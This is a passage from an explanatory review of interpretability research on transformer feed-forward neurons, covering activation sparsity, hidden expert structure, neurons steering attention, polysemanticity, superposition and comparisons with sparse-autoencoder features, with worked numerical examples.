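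| 5 | Late neurons raise the score of "Seattle" or of related words | Supported by individual examples, such as the neuron that promotes "John" |

A fact neuron would most likely be in step 2. To pass the two tests from the section on memory, it would have to support "Seattle" however the prompt is worded, without affecting other facts. The individual neurons in these studies don't pass these tests. Those with the clearest effects often support a whole relation, a broader concept or a particular answer word. For example, deleting the "John" neuron to remove one fact would also weaken an unrelated one.

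## Do neurons route information as well as store it?

Researchers who say that feed-forward neurons route information may mean selection, attention control or relaying. In selection, the activations determine which output vectors the layer adds for a given token. In attention control, a neuron changes what an attention head in a later layer does. In relaying, a neuron responds to information that attention has just brought to a token and turns it into something the rest of the model can use. Selection happens in every feed-forward layer and is hard to distinguish from memory lookup. Attention control and relaying are claims about particular neurons, and the evidence for them comes from a few examples.

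### What one neuron can pass on

Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because its output vector is fixed. An attention head in Llama-3.1-8B can carry 128 numbers from one token to another, while a neuron passes on only one number and stays at one token. A neuron can signal that something is present, or how strongly, but it can't copy an arbitrary vector.

Several neurons together can copy more. Two ReLU neurons with input vectors k and −k, and output vectors w and −w, add

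ReLU(k · x) w − ReLU(−k · x) w = (k · x) w

The pair passes on the number k · x with its sign intact. Copying a whole vector of d numbers this way takes 2d neurons, half of a classic layer. This copying adds little because the residual stream already carries the hidden state forward, so neurons are more useful as signals or switches.

### How few neurons a token uses

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured the share of activations above zero in Transformers with ReLU neurons. The average was 3.0 percent in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3 percent in an image model. T5-Base has 3,072 neurons per layer, so only about 92 add to the layer's output for a typical token. Before training, the share was about 50 percent, because random dot products are negative as often as positive.

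Different tokens activate different neurons. In one layer of T5, about 93.5 percent of the neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of 409,600 tokens, and every neuron was active at least occasionally.

Such low counts don't show that the selection is meaningful. Li and colleagues also trained image models on random labels, and every layer still had fewer than 10 percent of its neurons active. Activations were also sparse in models trained on random images. The researchers tentatively attribute sparsity to the training process, since the first gradient steps tend to push activations down whatever the data.

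Counting zeros doesn't work for gated neurons, so researchers remove weak activations and measure how much the model's performance drops. In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept, for each token, only the half of the neurons with the largest gate results, SiLU(g · x), in absolute value. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 72.8 to 68.2 in Llama-3-8B and from 75.2 to 72.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. This ranking ignores the up vector and the length of the output vector, so a better ranking might reduce the scores less.

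Tigges and colleagues removed far more in the test mentioned in the first section. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent. If the loss was 2 nats before the test, it rose by 0.058 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6 percent. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range.

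*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports this conclusion. It compares a layer's strongest neuron activations with the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the layer using a learned dictionary. The strongest activations accounted for most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features.

### A smaller share, but a larger number

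Goodfire's test left the always-on shared expert untouched. Counting that expert too, inneratom-ai calculate that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When they ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent.

They then applied this limit to 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that they have ordinary feed-forward layers without a router. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number per token:

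| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in T5 in 2022. Widening its layers lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number.

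The share measures how selective a model is, but a person trying to account for a prediction would have to examine the full number of neurons, so larger models are harder to interpret in that sense. Part of the increase in number may come from the test, though. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9 percent allows them a smaller absolute rise in loss. The limit is 0.087 nats at a loss of 3 nats, and 0.058 at a loss of 2. The test also requires the model to preserve its predictions on all kinds of text, and a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons.

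In mixture-of-experts models, the router may explain some of the selectivity. inneratom-ai found that the strongest activations of expert neurons fell on a few distinct tokens, but only when they measured the neurons on tokens that the router had sent to their expert. In two models, they replaced the router's grouping with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. They haven't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the current token, so the result may not carry over to Goodfire's model.

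### Hidden experts in dense layers

If a token uses only a few neurons, a dense layer might already consist of groups that work like experts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, tested this by converting trained T5 models into mixtures of experts:

1. They split each layer into groups of 32 neurons, putting neurons that were often active together into the same group.
2. They trained a small router to predict the sum of the positive activations in each group.
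3. For each input, they used only the groups with the highest predictions.

The converted models kept over 95 percent of their original performance while using 10 to 30 percent of their feed-forward parameters. The table shows the accuracy of T5-Large, in percent, with a fifth of its neurons. "Ideal" selection picks the groups whose actual activations add up to the most, which requires computing all the activations first:

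| Groups | Selection | Sentiment | Logical inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | None | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Often active together | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Often active together | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

With ideal selection, random groups do nearly as well as the carefully chosen ones. The main result therefore shows mostly that a few strong activations account for most of the layer's output, and it would hold even if the layer had no natural groups. The trained router gives better evidence for groups, because it performs better when neurons that are often active together share a group.

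Some groups in T5-Small were useful for more than 80 percent of inputs and others for less than 10 percent. Inputs that used the same rare group resembled one another. Zhao and colleagues found a similar division in gated models. They averaged each neuron's absolute activation over each of several dozen tasks, then divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean to get the coefficient of variation. A neuron with averages of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three tasks has a coefficient of about 0.08, while one with averages of 3, 0 and 0 has a coefficient of about 1.41.

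Most neurons in the first and last layers had low coefficients, so they were about equally active on every task. The middle layers contained many specialised neurons, and related tasks tended to activate the same ones. But Zhao and colleagues used only five examples per task, and related tasks may have similarly worded prompts, which could account for some of the overlap.

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, asked whether the structure is in the layer or in its inputs. He trained ordinary feed-forward layers, and mixtures of experts with the same number of active neurons, to imitate the middle feed-forward layer of each of three small language models. The mixtures were more accurate on hidden states from real text, but had no significant advantage on random inputs with the same mean and covariance.

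He gives a theoretical reason why the inputs matter. Suppose a layer has to reproduce its input, and each input is one of d perpendicular vectors. A mixture of experts can assign one single-neuron expert to each vector and use only one expert at a time, whereas an ordinary layer needs at least d neurons. If the inputs instead point in all directions equally, no mixture can reproduce them well with fewer than d/2 active neurons, unless it has an enormous number of possible combinations of experts. Expert-like behaviour thus depends on each hidden state combining only a few of many possible features.

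Boix-Adsera's results show that a mixture of experts can approximate a dense layer, but not that the layer's own neurons form experts. The mixtures had 10,000 or 100,000 experts, so they had far more neurons in total than the original layer.

### Neurons as on-off switches

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) describes feed-forward layers as making binary decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing. The paper studies the last layer of GPT-2 Small and counts a neuron as active if its activation exceeds 0.1. For each token, it measures how far the layer's output is from its best linear approximation.

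Seven neurons were active on most of the tokens where the linear approximation worked well, but on only 16 to 26 percent of those where it worked worst. Neuron 2123 was active on only 0.4 percent of the first group but 80.7 percent of the second. It was active on 0.5 percent of tokens when all seven neurons were active and 94.7 percent when none were. None of 1,000 random sets of neurons with comparable activity rates showed such a large difference, and the pattern was absent from an untrained model.

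The layer also mattered less when more of the seven neurons were active. Removing its entire output raised perplexity by 43.3 percent on tokens where none of the seven were active and by 10.1 percent where all seven were.

Neuron 2123 can't trigger the full computation, although Balogh at first calls it an exception handler that does. All neurons in a layer compute their activations at the same time from the same hidden state, so none can switch on the others. Neuron 2123 is also in the last layer, so no later attention head can respond to it. Balogh's ablation confirms this, since setting the neuron to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1 percent. He concludes that the neuron is "diagnostic, not causal".

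The evidence that the decision is binary is also weaker than it looks. Balogh tested how well classifiers could identify the quarter of tokens needing the most nonlinear processing, a task where always answering "no" would be right 75 percent of the time. A classifier given only whether each of eight neurons was on or off was right 79.2 percent of the time, and one given the exact activations was right 78.8 percent of the time. Balogh concludes that reducing the activations to on and off loses almost nothing, but neither classifier learned much from these neurons. The exact activations were clearly better for predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 36 percent of the variation compared with 22 percent for the on/off values.

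The pattern of one neuron opposing a group did not recur in GPT-2 Medium or Large. Balogh suggests that sharp switching may be a side effect of having few neurons, in which case it would reveal little about current models.

### Signals between neurons and attention heads

A neuron has more scope as a switch when attention heads follow it. A head scores each available token by taking the dot product of that token's key with a query, which the head computes from the current hidden state. If a neuron in an earlier layer has added a × w to the hidden state, the score of token j changes by

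a × (Q w) · kⱼ

where Q is the head's query matrix and kⱼ is the token's key. (This leaves out the rescaling steps.) The neuron's output vector is fixed, but its effect differs from token to token because the keys differ.

The neuron in GPT-2 Medium that makes a head attend more to the first token of the text, described in the section on types of neuron, probably works this way. With made-up scores for two tokens:

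| | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the first token | 0 | 5 |
| Score of "Mary" | 2 | 2 |
| Attention weight on "Mary" | 0.88 | 0.05 |

If the first token contributes almost nothing to the head's output, the neuron has nearly switched the head off. The neuron's activation is a single number, so it could never carry the whole vector about "Mary", but it has blocked the head from transferring that vector. This is the clearest way for a neuron to route information, though nobody has established how common such neurons are in current models.

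Influence also runs from heads to neurons. A neuron's input vector reads the hidden state, which is a sum, so the dot product splits into one part for each head that has contributed:

k · x = k · h₁ + k · h₂ + … + everything else

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used these parts to study next-token neurons, whose output vectors closely match the embedding of one token. They selected such neurons from the last layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, found the prompts that activated each neuron most strongly, and checked which heads had contributed unusually large parts.

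Different heads often triggered the same neuron in different contexts. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" responded to one head in rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and to another in phrases like "passport number". With either head, the neuron adds the same vector, which indicates that "number" is likely but not which context triggered the neuron.

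GPT-4 wrote an explanation of when each head was active and used it to predict the head's activity on new prompts. In GPT-2 Large, the average score was 0.575, where 0.5 is chance, so most explanations were poor, though some worked well.

Neo and colleagues also ablated the heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 models they tested, but small compared with the original probabilities. It may be small because other heads do the same job or compensate for the missing one. The test can't show that the effect passed through the neuron, because a head can also raise a token's score directly. Checking this would require removing the head's contribution only from the neuron's input.

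Stolfo and colleagues found more direct evidence in an entropy neuron that responds to repeated text. When they disabled the relevant attention heads, the neuron's activation fell.

### A division of labour with attention

If neurons mainly store information and attention mainly moves it, a model trained on a task that requires both should use neurons for the storing and attention for the moving. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) designed such a task in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. Each sequence contained a trigger token several times. Half the time, the token after the trigger was an answer that stayed the same within a sequence but differed between sequences. Otherwise, it was a noise token that was the same in every sequence. The model could learn the link between trigger and noise during training, but had to find the answer in the context.

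A small two-layer Transformer learned to predict the noise token about half the time, as it should. When the researchers removed its second feed-forward sublayer, the model predicted the answer with a probability of about 0.98. That sublayer held the noise association, while attention in the second layer focused on earlier places where the answer had followed the trigger and ignored places where noise had followed it.

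Chen and colleagues explain this difference with a simplified model that has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. They calculate how far the noise token's logit exceeds all the others after a single training step:

Feed-forward: η_F × α

Attention: approximately η_A × α / N

α is the probability of noise, N is the number of ordinary tokens in the vocabulary, and η_F and η_A are the learning rates of the feed-forward and attention parts. With α = 0.5, N = 65 and both learning rates set to 1, the feed-forward part is 0.5 and the attention part is about 0.008. The feed-forward layer reads the trigger directly, whereas untrained attention averages over the whole context, which dilutes the signal. A higher learning rate for attention could make up the difference, but it would also amplify random variation, so attention needs far more examples to learn the association reliably.

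Once the feed-forward layer has learned the noise, training pushes attention slightly more towards the answer than towards the noise. The division of labour thus arises because the feed-forward layer learns the noise faster, not because attention can't store it. In a model trained without feed-forward layers, the attention weights stored the noise association as well.

They then looked for the same division in Pythia-1B, using LASER, a method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. LASER replaces a weight matrix with a simpler approximation that keeps only its strongest directions. Applied to feed-forward matrices, it changed the model's predictions after "Madrid is located in":

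| Next token | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| "a" | 0.069 | 0.002 |

The full model had learned to predict "the" within about ten training steps, long before it learned to give the country. The weaker directions in these feed-forward matrices evidently supported generic continuations, and removing them let the model give a more specific answer.

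This doesn't mean that attention stores the fact about Madrid. Chen and colleagues count factual recall as reasoning because it combines a subject with a relation, but the experiments in the previous section suggest that earlier feed-forward layers supply much of the relevant information. The study therefore separates simple associations with the last token from predictions that need more context, which doesn't fully separate stored knowledge from reasoning.

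The benefit was also limited on harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LASER raised the accuracy of the model Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 percent when the prompt contained one worked example. With four or eight examples, it lowered the accuracy of all three models Chen and colleagues tested. The parts LASER removes contain some useful information, and a good prompt may already do much of what LASER does.

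### Separating storage from routing

Storage and selection are two descriptions of the same operation, because a memory lookup is only useful if it selects what to return. A neuron can also both store and relay information. The neuron for "number", for example, stores which token to promote and responds to attention heads that have recognised a suitable context.

When a neuron controls attention, its effect depends on what later heads do, so a neuron that mainly switches a head off need not promote any recognisable word. Researchers could test for this by ablating a neuron twice, once normally and once with all later attention weights fixed at their original values. If fixing the weights removes most of the damage, the neuron works mainly by redirecting attention; if not, it matters for some other reason. Stolfo and colleagues similarly froze the rescaling factor to explain entropy neurons.

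The remaining damage could still have several causes, so further tests would have to separate them:

| Possible role | Intervention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting stored content directly | Let the contribution reach only the final matrix | Most of the neuron's effect remains |
| Relaying what a head brought in | Remove that head's contribution from the neuron's input only | The activation and its effect on the output both fall |
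| Preparing input for later neurons | Hide the contribution from later feed-forward layers only | Most of the neuron's effect disappears |

The last role may be the most common, since Oh and colleagues found that most neurons in the largest models they studied act mainly through later neurons. Running these tests on a random sample of neurons in a gated model would show how often each role occurs. Researchers would also need to test groups of neurons, since backups can hide a single neuron's effect.

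## Are single neurons too mixed in meaning to interpret?

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, add unrelated concepts to the residual stream, or both. A model can also have features that no single neuron represents, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. The evidence differs for each of these problems, though researchers have often treated them as one. Many neurons are active on texts that seem unrelated. In recent models, however, most of a neuron's strong activations appear to serve one main purpose, and a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. The evidence for features that no single neuron represents comes mostly from very small models, and the newer findings about neurons don't overturn it.

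### Three features in two neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. Superposition could explain such a mixture. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, but the model needs to distinguish three features. It can give each feature its own combination of activations:

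| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| HTTP request | 0 | 1 |
| Citation | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, and neither stands for citations alone. But neurons in a later layer can still recover all three features from the two activations, n₁ and n₂:

Korean text = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)

HTTP request = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)

Citation = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

For a citation, the results are 0, 0 and 1. The scheme fails if Korean text and an HTTP request coincide, because both neurons are then active, as they are for a citation. Such errors are rare if the features are rare. If each feature is independently present on 1 percent of tokens, two or more coincide on only 0.03 percent of tokens, but if each is present half the time, that rises to 50 percent and the scheme is useless.

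*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn such arrangements when the useful features are rare. If language models do the same, features may share a neuron merely because they seldom interfere with each other. A list of the texts that activate the neuron would then reveal little, and researchers would have to find the combinations of neurons that represent features instead.

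### Ratings from a one-layer model

To look for such combinations, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a Transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder rewrites the layer's list of activations, x, as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a combination of neurons, each f is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises the sum of the strengths, so only a few features are active on any token. The dictionary the researchers studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

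One of the researchers then rated neurons and features without knowing which were which. The rater saw samples from evenly spaced levels of activation and scored them out of 14, based on confidence in an interpretation, how well the activating and promoted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The gap was smaller when Claude used automated descriptions to judge which tokens a unit promotes. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

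The ratings are strong evidence that this model's neurons were hard to interpret, but weaker evidence about large models. The 512 neurons had to cover everything from legal text to computer code, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has 28 times as many in each layer. The features also had an advantage because there were eight times as many of them as neurons, so each could cover a narrower subject. The researchers also left out 460 features that were never or almost never active.

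### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues themselves give an example in which training favours a mixed neuron although there is no superposition at all. Suppose that four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, are equally common and each has its own next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it is on for A and B, the model always has to guess between two:

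On for A only: loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

On for A and B: loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss. In practice, too, when the researchers trained models whose neurons were usually active one at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists causes of polysemanticity other than superposition. For instance, features may be perpendicular to one another but not aligned with individual neurons. If two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), the features don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both.

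It is still unclear whether feed-forward layers use superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved that they could by constructing a layer that detects, for every pair among m features, whether both are present. Apart from logarithmic factors, the layer needs a number of neurons proportional to m^(2/3). If the number of features grows eightfold, the number of pairs grows about 64-fold but the number of neurons only about fourfold. This construction doesn't show that training finds such solutions. One trained network seemed to have found one, computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, however, its advantage came from an unintended mixing of inputs in the training task and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

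Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models use superposition to compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression more because, in Llama-3.1-8B for example, 458,752 neurons all write to the same 4,096 coordinates. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. Linsefors also cites VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. This last argument depends on whether VPD finds all the components. By contrast, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the view that neurons are polysemantic, with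 each one contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context.

### Training models to have cleaner neurons

Some researchers have tried to change the neurons instead of decomposing them. In 2022 a team at Anthropic replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, the softmax linear unit:

SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

The softmax runs over all the neurons in a layer, so it largely preserves a signal concentrated in one neuron and weakens one spread over several. With four neurons, inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give a first activation of about 3.8, while inputs of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give activations of 0.5 each. The share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from 35 to 60 percent.

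The design needed an extra normalisation step after SoLU to perform well, and this step can amplify weak, widely spread signals again. The team suspected that SoLU made some features easier to see while hiding others more deeply. Still, some SoLU neurons were not accidents of the design, because Bricken and colleagues later found learned features in an ordinary model that matched SoLU neurons for hexadecimal numbers, text in capitals and base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

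OpenAI's 2025 weight-sparse Transformers restrict connections instead of activations. During training, the researchers force most weights to zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes the result as smaller and more disentangled circuits. But sparser weights made the models less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

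Both designs show that architecture affects how much neurons mix meanings, but neither can make neurons easier to interpret in a model already trained without it.

### Comparing neurons with learned features in larger models

Learned features had looked far better than neurons in the one-layer model, but the difference was much smaller when researchers tested larger ones. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compares the two in five models with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. One test trains a small probe on a few units to predict properties such as sentiment. These are the average scores for a middle layer, along with scores for a model with random weights:

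| Units available to the probe | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Only the ten strongest neurons on each token | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Neurons score nearly as well as learned features on this test, but the random model doesn't score much lower, and it even outscores the ten strongest neurons of the trained models. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a clear meaning.

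Neurons did better than autoencoder features on absorption, which measures how much a simple concept, such as words beginning with "S", is split among several features. Neurons scored 0.000 in both models, compared with 0.087 and 0.097 for the autoencoders (lower is better). The random model also scored close to zero (0.007 and 0.002), so the neurons' advantage isn't evidence of interpretability either.

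In the study's manual evaluation, which is more relevant, people found units that stood for recognisable concepts about as easily among the neurons as among the learned features. This weakens the case for preferring autoencoders, but both kinds of unit could still be hard to interpret.

### One main job with offshoots

Cammarata makes the stronger claim in the October 2026 essay that most neurons in modern models are easy to interpret. Besides the 90 percent of poles in Qwen3-32B with one main job, preliminary audits found about 7 percent with two related jobs and only about 2 to 4 percent that were not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, so if the poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole.

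Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which the range of text a neuron responds to grows step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step follows from the one before, because "diy" contains "iy" and means "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

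Some of the evidence that single neurons can be interpreted comes from image models. When Cammarata and others first studied the image classifier InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. Versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes also remained interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should instead combine unrelated features in the same neuron.

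The language-model evidence is less complete. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and several. A plausible link between two subjects also doesn't prove that a neuron grew along it, because a person can connect almost any two subjects with enough intermediate steps. A useful control would be to ask people to explain random pairs of subjects in the same way, without telling them which pairs share a neuron. Training records are better evidence because they can show whether the intermediate steps occurred in that order. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow this way, but the essay doesn't establish how many of the mixtures in Qwen3-32B formed like this.

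### Few roles, and descriptions that predict

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activations mainly by their role in the model rather than by the subject of the text. They trace which earlier neurons drive an activation and which later ones it affects, then group similar patterns into modes. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single mode or one that was much more important than the rest. For instance, one neuron for "Colorado" has a rare second mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but report that those with several important modes have only a few.

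This standard differs from the one used in 2023. A neuron that activates on texts about two unrelated subjects can have a single mode if the same later neurons use its output in the same way. This way of counting is reasonable for anyone who wants to know how the model works, but it means a finding of few modes can't refute an earlier finding that people saw no common theme in the activating texts.

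In the first of three tests by Tigges and colleagues, a judge model used the descriptions to detect active neurons with 95 percent accuracy, but the comparison with random text made this fairly easy. Suppose a neuron responds only to the Titanic and its description says "ships". Passages about other ships would show that the description is too broad, but random passages rarely mention ships, so it would still score well.

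The judge's 95 percent accuracy would also be less useful in ordinary text, where most neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage per 1,000, and the judge is right about 95 percent of both active and inactive passages, then among 100,000 passages it would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995. Fewer than 2 percent of the passages it selected would strongly activate the neuron.

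In the second, more demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that the best possible replacement could undo. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.08 of that, the predicted values would undo about 0.058. The descriptions capture much of what matters about strong activations, but miss more than a quarter of it even by this measure.

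In the third test, a model used the description to write new text, and some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows only that the description names something that activates the neuron, which could also have unrelated triggers that the description omits.

### What a neuron adds

The "John" neuron shows that a neuron can be active on unrelated texts and still add one clear concept. It would be worse if a neuron's output vector combined two concepts, such as "John" and "volcano", and added both every time. Other neurons would then have to cancel the unwanted one.

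Shone and Dunlap looked for cases where a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once, by reading output vectors with the J-lens and by switching neurons off. They found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If this holds generally, much of the polysemanticity found in earlier studies was in the texts that activate neurons, not in what the neurons contribute.

A gated neuron might promote two unrelated concepts, one at its positive pole and the other at its negative pole, but never both at once. The J-lens could also miss a second concept, especially in early layers.

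This finding does not necessarily conflict with the results of Avrahamy and colleagues, whose method finds many groups of tokens in one neuron's weights. The method searches for a new group in each of 50 rounds, so it will return many groups even for a neuron with one broad subject, and the groups may be closely related.

Shone and Dunlap also tested the objection that representations change from layer to layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This helps researchers compare neurons across layers, though it doesn't make any one neuron's inputs less mixed.

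### What counts as one concept

Researchers who disagree about how many neurons have a single meaning may be using different tests. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that studies have called a unit monosemantic because it is active on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. The "John" neuron isn't active on a coherent set of inputs if we group texts by subject, but it has a short description ("adds John") and, as far as the two prompts show, one causal role.

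How mixed a neuron looks also depends heavily on how weak activations are treated. Cammarata describes a neuron that is strongly active on the Titanic and weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Lowering the activation threshold changes its apparent subject from a single ship to a loose collection of related things. Some of its activations looked unrelated to the Titanic until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The tool evaluated each activation using only the preceding text, which made the neuron look more mixed than it was.

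Strong activations probably deserve more attention, because they have most of the effect on the model. But ignoring the weak ones narrows the claim from "this neuron has one meaning" to "this neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active". This matters if someone wants to use the neuron as an alarm, because a weak activation could have either of two causes.

The choice of texts is a further problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) objects that interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so descriptions need to hold on unusual texts as well as familiar ones. The writer suggests testing them on gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. A neuron's description may be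 accurate on web text but fail on these inputs. The record-high activations that Tigges and colleagues produced don't answer this objection, because they came from texts that the model wrote to match the description.

Evidence from more models is also needed. The 90 percent estimate comes from Qwen3-32B and the causal modes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, two models from the same developer. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. But *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes most neurons in Gemma-2-2B as dense and polysemantic, and says inspecting their activations is usually uninformative. That model is much smaller, and the post is explicitly experimental, so the disagreement could come from differences in the models or the methods. inneratom-ai, who disputed how far Goodfire's sparsity results extend to other models, have announced a labelling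 study to test the 90 percent estimate.

### Features that no neuron shows

Even a model whose neurons all had perfectly clear meanings could have features that studying neurons one by one would miss. The strongest example in Bricken and colleagues' work is a learned feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active.

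The researchers then looked for a single neuron that responded to Arabic script as the feature did. They checked the 20 texts that activated each neuron most and found Arabic script in only one text, for one neuron. The neuron whose activations most resembled the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature was a weighted combination of neurons, 27 of which had substantial weights. When the researchers subtracted it from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

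Such combinations were common. In a replication that accompanied the paper, Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model. A single neuron accounted well for about 4 percent of the features, two to ten neurons accounted for another 4 percent, and the remaining 92 percent were spread across more neurons. Image models provide some further evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in the image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

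A sparse autoencoder may invent some of the features it finds. Méloux and colleagues include sparse autoencoders among the methods that produce plausible explanations of random networks. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling their model's weights and training a new autoencoder on it. The new autoencoder found many features for single tokens, but they could make little sense of the others. They also compared two models trained from different random starting points. The typical feature in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both results suggest that many of the features found in trained models reflect something the models learned.

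It is harder to say how many such features larger models have. The SAEBench study also compared neurons with transcoder features, and most of the transcoder features had no similar neuron. The unmatched features could be real features that the neurons represent jointly or artifacts of the transcoder, and either would explain the lack of overlap.

Cammarata's account of neurons is compatible with hidden features. Suppose that the table at the start of this section described different texts:

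| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French politics | 1 | 0 |
| English football | 0 | 1 |
| French football | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are the same as before, but each neuron now has one clear meaning, France for one and football for the other. French football still has no neuron of its own, and a later neuron could detect it with the same formula, ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1). Likewise, a neuron for non-English languages could count as clean by Cammarata's standard and still help represent Arabic in combination with other neurons.

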